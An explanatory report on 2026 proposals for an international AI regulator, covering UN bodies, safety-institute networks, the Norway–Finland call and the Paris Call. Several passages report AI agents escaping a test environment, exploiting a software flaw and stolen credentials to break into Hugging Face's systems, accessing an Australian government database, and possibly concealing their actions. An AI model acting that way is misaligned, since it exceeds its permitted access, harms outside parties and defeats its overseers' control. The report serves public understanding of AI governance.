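# Proposals for an international AI regulator, and why the United States and China hold back

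## What an international AI body would be, and what exists already

Governments disagree about whether the most capable AI systems need an international body to oversee them. In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a joint statement asking UN members to explore one, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026; "the 2026 Call"). The United States and China, which host the leading developers, did not join. The United States rejects the idea of global AI governance, while China wants governance through the UN but opposes calls it sees as containment (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

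An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label when better ones appear. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on two numbers. Compute is an attractive basis for rules because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists.

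Many developers keep their models' parameters on their own servers and sell access. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw them once they are published. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a pathogen, before its release. For an open-weight model, this testing is the last chance to keep a dangerous ability from becoming publicly available.

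### Four jobs a body can have

"International body" covers any standing organisation that states set up, and these organisations differ enormously in what they can do to a state.

The mildest job an international AI body could have is to assess the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews the published research on climate and summarizes the findings, but it can't stop a government from building coal plants. Such a panel's influence comes from trust. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that scientific panels need both political backing from governments and freedom from their interference, and that they weaken when they lose that balance.

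A body can also set standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, publishes the dimensions of the shipping container. A country may ignore them, but then its containers will not fit other countries' ships and cranes. The pressure to comply comes from trade, and sometimes from national laws that refer to the standard, rather than from ISO. In AI, standards would specify what common safeguards involve. Common safeguards are safety measures that several countries agree to require, such as testing before release and incident reporting.

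Verification requires more of a state. Outsiders check whether a state or company keeps to an agreed rule, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do when they visit nuclear plants and account for the material there. A state that accepts such visits gives up some secrecy and some control over who enters its most sensitive sites.

Enforcement is the most far-reaching power an international body can have. The UN Security Council can order every member state to cut trade with a country, whether or not that country consents. The United States and China each hold a veto there, so either can block such an order against itself.

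A regulator, in the strict sense, has binding rules and can check for breaches and act on them. Most current proposals are for something weaker. The 2026 Call covers standards, verification and meetings of states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers an agreed duty. In October 2026, about 400 researchers went further and asked for a body that would enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

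### Treaties and political statements

A treaty creates duties under international law only for the states that accept it, which usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty to show that it supports the text and intends to ratify it. It takes on the duties when it later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Many treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect.

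One such treaty exists for AI, but it has not yet taken effect. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Twenty-one parties had signed by June 2026, including the United States. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The treaty needs five to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Signing has therefore committed the United States to very little so far.

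Even if it took effect, the convention would give its parties some choice in how they deal with companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" instead.

A political statement needs no ratification and creates no legal duty. A government that ignores one it has signed faces embarrassment at most. The 2026 Call is a political statement, as is the Paris statement from the AI Action Summit of February 2025. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can pass resolutions that create UN bodies and appoint people to them with full legal effect inside the organisation, but it can generally only recommend how member states should behave.

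### What the United Nations has set up

The UN's current arrangements for AI date back to the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital technology that all 193 member states adopted in 2024 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Governments write "we commit" throughout the *Global Digital Compact*, but it is an annex to a General Assembly resolution and sets no penalty for breaking a commitment. The last of its five objectives concerns AI. *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists that objective's broad goals: assess where AI is heading, make national approaches compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency and human oversight. Elsewhere in the Compact, governments commit to developing and spreading safe open AI models by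 2030. That commitment may conflict with later efforts to control the most capable models tightly.

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly acted on the AI objective by creating two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their powers and the limits on them, including that both may deal only with non-military AI. The UN handles military uses separately. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a UN group of government experts that is still discussing a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

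The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not sit on it. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN record of the meeting, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows that the proposed members included two from the United States. In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

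The Panel's only job is assessment, which it does by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Each year it must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add shorter thematic briefs. The Assembly gave it no right to test models, enter laboratories or demand company records, so what it can learn about a frontier model depends on what developers and outside researchers disclose. The Panel's findings need no approval from the UN, whereas governments approve the summaries of its climate counterpart, the IPCC, line by line. This independence protects the science, but it also means that no government has endorsed the conclusions.

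The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in a preliminary report on 1 July that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It added that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that clear evidence may arrive too late. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The second publication was a brief, which the Panel announced on 21 September under the title *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. It concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was evaluating the agents. The Panel found that, at the least, basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It also raised the more serious possibility that current training methods lead agents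 to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The Panel could tell governments within months what it thought had gone wrong, but it could not require OpenAI to change anything.

The Global Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year, open to every UN member state and to companies, researchers and civil society groups. The first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Its written output was a summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, who saw agreement emerging in four areas. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists them: AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks; the gap between countries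 in computing power, data and skills; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for governments, companies and institutions to cooperate. None of the four contains a rule for developers or a duty for states. They show that much of what most governments come to such a meeting to discuss is access to AI rather than control of it.

The next Dialogue is planned for New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs have a slightly stronger brief, since they must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Money is short. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. It can reconsider their terms when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Oweke, who helped to secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that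 they might get "more teeth" at that review and that he expected little material change at the UN before then. Any member state can propose a new resolution sooner.

### The network of safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models and study their risks. In November 2024, ten of them formed a network, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member and has put its effort into its own international AI organisation.

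In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself a forum for technical expertise. Its members planned to run joint tests and to share results "as appropriate", which leaves each member free to share nothing. The Network cannot oblige a developer to hand over a model. A member may have such powers under its own law, as the EU does under its AI Act, but they extend only as far as its jurisdiction.

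The group has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remains a member. It objects to global governance, and the network compares testing methods without governing anyone.

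The Network finished its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, which Britain's AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The guidance advises independent testers on tests that a computer can mark. Testers should first write down exactly which ability they are testing, then choose questions that measure it. The questions must be hard enough to distinguish the best models from one another, and preferably absent from the model's training data. Testers should then do what the Network calls capability elicitation, adjusting the instructions and settings until the model performs at the level the test is meant to measure. A tester who does this badly can wrongly report that a model lacks an ability.

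Any rule with a capability threshold depends on shared testing methods. If two institutes test the same model in different ways, one may place it above the threshold and the other below, and their governments will then argue about the test instead of the model. The Network's guidance covers only part of the problem. It leaves out deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and most of the issues specific to testing agents. The UN Panel now sees the governance challenge moving toward agents, and the Network has named them as a focus of its next work.

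More countries are building institutes. Germany decided in June 2026 to create one. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that the German government has not yet decided what happens when the institute's researchers uncover a serious risk. The Network's members have not agreed on a common approach to this either.

### Technical standards bodies

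ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), develop formal technical standards for AI through a joint committee. Their members are national standards organisations, and both the American and the Chinese ones take part in the committee. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it follows the standard, but the audit examines the company's procedures and does not establish that a particular model is safe. Adoption is voluntary unless a contract or a national law requires it.

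The ITU also writes technical standards, and its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has argued that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements, as Stokel-Walker reports. Companies may write such standards first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an AI safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could in principle hold developers to a rule by contract, which neither the UN Panel nor the Network can do, but only those developers that choose to join.

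## The joint statements of 2025 and 2026

Two joint statements that often come up in the debate over an international AI body are easy to confuse. The Paris statement came out of the AI Action Summit in February 2025. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. It did not propose a regulator. The 2026 Call, which neither the United States nor China signed, raises the possibility of a new institution. Both can also be confused with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched in November 2026 and which companies signed alongside governments.

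### The summits before Paris

The Paris summit was the third in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration there, as did the European Union. The signatories called the risks of AI "inherently international in nature" and resolved to work on them together, but set no rules. Data Center Knowledge's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks* reports that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, sat on stage next to Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. Wu called AI governance "a common task faced by humanity" and promised more dialogue on keeping the technology under human control. The 2026 Call rests on much the same principle, so the principle alone probably does not explain why China stayed out.

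The next day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that government agencies would test new models before and after release. According to Out-Law News, a legal news service, the ten included the United States but not China. China signed only the general text at this first summit.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to identify the threshold at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. China did not join the agreement. Sixteen companies, at least one of them Chinese, signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish how they would measure their models' risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says the governments meant to have proposals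 on thresholds ready to discuss before they met again in France.

### The Paris statement of February 2025

France, which chaired the third summit with India, widened the agenda. Most of the priorities in the Paris statement, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, concern the uses and benefits of AI. The signatories wanted to make AI accessible to more countries, keep it open, transparent, ethical and safe, prevent a few firms from dominating the market, and shape its effects on jobs. They also wanted AI to use less energy and governments to coordinate better. On safety, they praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention the shared thresholds promised in Seoul.

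On international governance, the statement's signatories mostly supported work already under way at the UN, including plans for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that the General Assembly set up that August. The statement did not call for a regulator, inspections or a standard-setting body.

About 60 countries and organisations signed, among them China, India, Japan, Canada, the EU and the African Union Commission. The total varies slightly between accounts because some governments joined after the summit.

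The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. The United States had the opposite concern, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity to deal with the risks of rapidly advancing AI. A government's refusal to sign the Paris statement is therefore poor evidence of whether it wants stricter or looser rules.

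The next summit in the series took place in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its closing declaration, a general text built around voluntary initiatives. As at Bletchley, both countries were willing to endorse a joint text that required little of them.

### The statement by four Security Council members

On 31 December 2025, four members of the UN Security Council issued a short statement on AI and international security. Slovenia, whose two-year term ended that day, initiated it, and France, Denmark and Greece supported it. The four countries said AI could help keep the peace, warned of the risks of using it irresponsibly, and described it as an "enabler" of cyber and information threats. They added that any use must respect international law, including the laws of war and human rights law.

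The four promised to keep the implications of AI for the Council's work under review, but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, attributes this caution to a dispute among UN members over whether the Security Council should have any role in AI governance. It sees the vagueness as useful because interested members can now raise AI in the Council without first settling that dispute. That seems fair, but the statement gave those members little to do after raising it. Of the four, only Denmark was among the first signatories of the 2026 Call nine months later.

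### What the 2026 Call says about the danger

The 2026 Call fits on one page. It opens with the benefits of AI and then turns to the risks of frontier models. The leaders write that capable systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They do not name an incident, but the description closely fits the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which the UN's scientific panel examined in its September brief. According to OpenAI's disclosure, as reported by Fortune (2026), two of its models, one newly released and one an unreleased research system, broke out of a closed test environment. They found and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's systems.

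The leaders also cite scientists and executives who fear that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks. Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had both recently argued for slowing down. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, found such warnings hard to ignore. In an interview with the news agency NTB, published five days before the launch, he said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

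The leaders conclude from this that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They do not define control, so a government could take it to mean that people must always be able to switch a system off, or that people must approve each important decision, which is much more demanding. The principle covers all AI, although the title mentions only frontier models. It also has no exception for military systems, whereas the General Assembly restricted its scientific panel and Global Dialogue to non-military AI. The only other limit on use is that AI must comply with international law.

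The Call does not ask anyone to stop or slow development. Støre said at the launch that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control, but the text does not require this. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, described the choice as one between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and said he preferred cooperation (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

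### What it asks of companies and governments

The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. An outsider who can only type questions into a finished product learns much less than one who can switch off its safeguards or examine how it works inside. The Call does not specify how much access is enough or who counts as qualified.

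The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because only a government can require every company to run tests. AFP's report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), says the leaders urged "binding" safety measures. They did want testing to be compulsory, but the Call is not binding and does not commit its signatories to pass the laws that would make testing compulsory at home.

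The Call has two larger gaps. It does not ask a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests. Testing before release would also come too late for an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where the models escaped during a test and one of them had not been released. Preventing such an accident would take rules on how developers contain models inside their own laboratories.

The requests to governments and regional organisations deal with such accidents more directly. The leaders want them to share reports of serious safety incidents, so that one country's regulator can learn from another country's accident. The leaders also want common standards, and access for every region to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The request for access addresses developing countries' fear of being left behind, which they raised repeatedly when the Security Council debated AI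 in September 2025. It may help explain why Kenya and South Africa signed a text that is mostly about restraint.

Some signatories would have to change more than others. EU law already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, so the European Commission was asking others to do something similar to what it already does. A country with no AI regulator would first have to decide who receives the reports.

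### What "explore creating" commits a government to

In the part of the Call that matters most for an international body, the leaders ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". The Call sets no deadline, names no forum for the talks and provides no money. A government could study the idea for a year, decide against it and still have done what the leaders asked.

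Stubb went further than the agreed text when he spoke for himself. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release in Finnish from the President of the Republic of Finland, he encourages UN members to act so that the world has institutions with these powers. The difference suggests, though it does not prove, that some signatories would go no further than exploring. The commitment may still have some political use, because a government that has asked the UN to explore an institution would find it awkward to vote against a General Assembly resolution that starts a study of one.

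The institution would have three functions, and each is weaker than it may sound.

- **Set standards.** It could write down how to test a model for a dangerous ability and what precautions should follow. The Call does not say that states or companies would have to obey, so the standards could be as voluntary as those of ISO.
- **Enable verification.** To enable checks is less than to carry them out. The institution could develop methods, train evaluators or approve independent testers without ever sending an inspector of its own into a data centre. The phrase leaves room for inspections, but states would have to agree to them separately.
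- **Convene states.** It could call a meeting when a model crosses a capability threshold. It could not order anyone to attend or tell a developer to stop.

For example, experts at the institution would agree in advance on a test of whether a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and on the score that counts as crossing the threshold. Evaluators would run the test or check that the developer had run it properly. If the model reached that score, the institution would call governments together. They could share what they knew and agree on precautions, or leave without agreeing on anything. The developer could release the model in the meantime unless a national law prevented it.

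Even this modest sequence depends on information from developers, and most of the leading ones are in countries that have not signed. The Call does not explain how the institution would learn that an American or Chinese model had crossed a threshold.

The last of the three functions has already been misunderstood. A fact box credited to NTB in the article by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen describes the institution as summoning states that cross the limits, which makes it sound like a court. Under the Call, states would meet when a model reaches a certain level of ability, even if none of them had done anything wrong.

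The same journalists report that Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, was asked on the day of the launch what a call would change. He partly accepted the implied criticism, answering that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had when the research frontier belonged to a few companies in a few countries.

### Who signed the 2026 Call, and who did not

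The President of the Republic of Finland published the text on 21 September 2026 with 22 names. They come from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway
- **Elsewhere in Europe:** Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain, and the European Commission
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
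- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **North America and Oceania:** Canada and Australia

A president or head of government signed for most countries. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and both the president and the prime minister signed for Finland.

News reports give slightly different totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission when the Dutch government published the Call on 22 September. Another country may have joined overnight, since the Call remains open to other leaders. A simpler explanation is that someone reached 21 countries by leaving the Commission's president out of the 22 names and counting Finland twice.

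Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* adds South Korea. The governments in the network of safety institutes already work together on testing, but five of its ten founding members (France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) did not back the Call at its launch. The other five, Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore, did.

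Countries that stay away are not always opposed, as Le Monde Informatique points out about France, whose minister for AI had not commented. Seven weeks later France hosted a declaration that cites the 2026 Call as part of its groundwork. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker his own global agreement through the G20. On 12 November his government agreed to work more closely with Norway on AI, including on international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The United States and China, however, each have deeper objections.

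### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. Six states signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had signed the 2026 Call. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four research and civil society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation of Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

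Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China or any Chinese company. The United States did not sign either, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise that policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework will focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories will publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format to make them comparable, and create a public collection that could hold testing methods and results. They also commit to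 "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, and independent evaluators will check that compliance.

Stanciuc adds that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting down their models. Macron also wanted faster warnings after serious accidents, and Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that the participants supported this. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies on either side of the July break-in, were among the signatories.

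The official English versions differ by one word. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version omits verification. This difference may be a sign that the governments will find it hard to agree on inspections.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. CeSIA had helped to organise a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on "red lines", things that no AI system should be allowed to do, but the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk. The wording largely supports the complaint. A promise to comply with national standards is only as strict as those standards, and it requires nothing where a country has none. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, so much depends on what the US government,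 which did not sign, chooses to require. Companies may also disagree with outsiders about which findings are too sensitive to publish.

The declaration has one advantage over the 2026 Call, in which governments made requests of companies that had promised nothing. In Paris the companies made their own promises, which customers, journalists and regulators can quote back at them, though this puts only weak pressure on the companies.

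### How the texts compare

| | Paris statement | Four-state statement | 2026 Call | Paris Call for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | February 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| **Signatories at launch** | About 60 countries and organisations | Slovenia, France, Denmark, Greece | 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 research and civil society groups |
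| **United States** | Refused | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Attended, did not sign |
| **China** | Signed | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| **Main content** | Wider access, sustainability, better coordination | Respect for international law; continued attention from the Security Council | Compulsory testing, shared incident reports, exploring a new institution | Common evaluation framework, published findings, compliance with national standards |
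| **Legally binding** | No | No | No | No |

Support appears to shrink as the requests become more specific, from about 60 signatories to 20 countries and then to six. The figure of six may be misleading, because the Paris Call began as the declaration of a single meeting and remains open to others. The change in China's position is clearer. China signed general statements on cooperation at Bletchley and in Paris in 2025, but signed neither of the 2026 texts that call for outside evaluation of frontier models.

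## The case for an international body

The single-page 2026 Call gives few reasons for a new institution. Speakers made the case more fully two days later, at a UN Security Council meeting on frontier AI. There are five main arguments. One country's models can harm people in another. Developers and governments fear falling behind if they are careful alone. Dozens of separate testing systems would cost more than a shared one and find fewer problems. Warnings about accidents have to cross borders quickly. Countries with no frontier developers run risks they have no say in. Matching national rules would answer some of these arguments without a global body.

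### The Security Council briefing of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency that month and convened the meeting, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that can be used for harmful as well as peaceful purposes.

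AI was already a prominent subject at the UN that week, coming up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Days before the session opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. AFP's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026) reports that he also called for coordinated international action on AI's risks. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, reports in *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that he welcomed the 2026 Call when it came out.

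Much of the case rests on a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside organisations' real systems during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). On the day of the Security Council briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

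Yoshua Bengio spoke first and made the most extensive demands. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy. They would also have to report all security incidents and carry liability insurance.

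Sam Altman of OpenAI followed. He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. These two positions do not fit together perfectly, since even a strong case leaves some chance of error. His requests to governments were more practical, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, describes them:

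- common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping humans in oversight, so that countries can compare evidence and verify compliance
- rapid reporting of incidents
- secure channels between governments, the operators of infrastructure and technical experts

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked states to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for handling misuse and loss of control, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was the third company head to speak. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

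Governments could meet all of Altman's and Amodei's requests without founding a new organisation. Altman had gone further in July by proposing a body to govern the leading laboratories and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he modelled the proposal on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

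The United States told the UN Security Council it opposed any new structure for global governance, while China warned countries against forming exclusive technology blocs. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, thought the UN was not leading the world's discussions on AI but still had a place in them (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

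### Harm that crosses borders

Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat "none can contain alone". An AI agent running in California can break into a computer in Canberra over the internet, and a criminal or terrorist can use a model thousands of miles from the people who built it. The victim's government can defend its own networks and ban a product at home, but it has no authority over a foreign laboratory. It depends on the developer's own government, which has less reason to be strict when many of the possible victims are foreigners. On this argument, governments should agree on a minimum level of care and require it of every developer on their territory.

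The Australian case supports the first step of this argument unusually well, because an American company's agent reached a system belonging to another country's government. But the incidents of 2026 involved computer systems, so they are much weaker evidence about the biological and chemical attacks that France and Amodei also fear.

Even if every step is right, the argument mostly supports good rules in the few countries where developers work. Strict laws in the United States and China alone would cover most of today's frontier models. Other governments would still want assurance that both countries enforced their laws, which is a reason for verification but not necessarily for a body with nearly 200 members. The argument for wide membership gets stronger as more countries become able to build dangerous models, because a developer that dislikes the rules in one of them can move to another.

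Some supporters also argue from history. Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that states had dealt with earlier dangerous technologies, from nuclear arms to aviation, by agreeing on rules and building institutions, according to a UN transcript. Barrot made the same comparison with nuclear technology a year later. These precedents show that rivals can sometimes agree, though AI may be harder to inspect than a reactor or an airliner.

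### The fear of being careful alone

Thorough testing takes time. A developer that delays a model for two months to test it may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. A government that imposes the delay may worry about losing economic or military power to another country. Each might accept the delay if it knew that the others would too. A common rule would give them that assurance, so they could all be more careful without falling behind.

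Altman's July proposal relies on this reasoning, and Anthropic has made a similar appeal to its competitors. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein calls it an unprecedented regime of AI arms control and says it may be imperative, though it will be difficult to achieve.

Supporters of common rules disagree about how much the race constrains the companies. Bengio told the Council that the race is "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' choices. The companies had said they would slow down if they could. He replied that they could, but that nobody should count on them to do so. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI was not locked in a race that forced it into rash decisions, and that it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

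If Altman is right, a company can be careful without a treaty, but outsiders can't easily check his assurance. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. The releases don't prove the companies were reckless, because they may have tested those models for months, but the public can't tell whether either company had slowed down at all.

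Amodei gave the Council a stronger version of the argument. He said Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but that the risks were bigger than any one company. Whether or not developers have a choice about racing, a developer's own caution cannot protect people from what careless developers build.

A national law is enough to solve this problem between companies in the same country. OpenAI has asked the US Congress for one, with requirements for the most advanced systems that include testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that Amodei argued in a June essay that outside testing of models should be mandatory and that the government should be able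 to block those with unacceptable risks. A law like this would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google equally, so none would lose ground to the others by obeying it.

A national law does nothing about countries' fear of one another. Only an agreement that includes both the United States and China would remove most of that fear, and the two could make one on their own. A body that neither joined would barely reduce the fear, however many other members it had. OpenAI seems to have understood how much depends on these two countries. In May 2026 it backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

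### One set of tests instead of fifty

Developers usually release the same model in many countries. If fifty governments each designed their own tests, a developer would have to do much the same work fifty times. Relatively few people know how to test a frontier model well, and fifty agencies competing to hire them might each end up with too few to find a subtle danger. The agencies' results would also be hard to compare. On this view, governments would do better to agree on what to test and how, and to accept one another's results.

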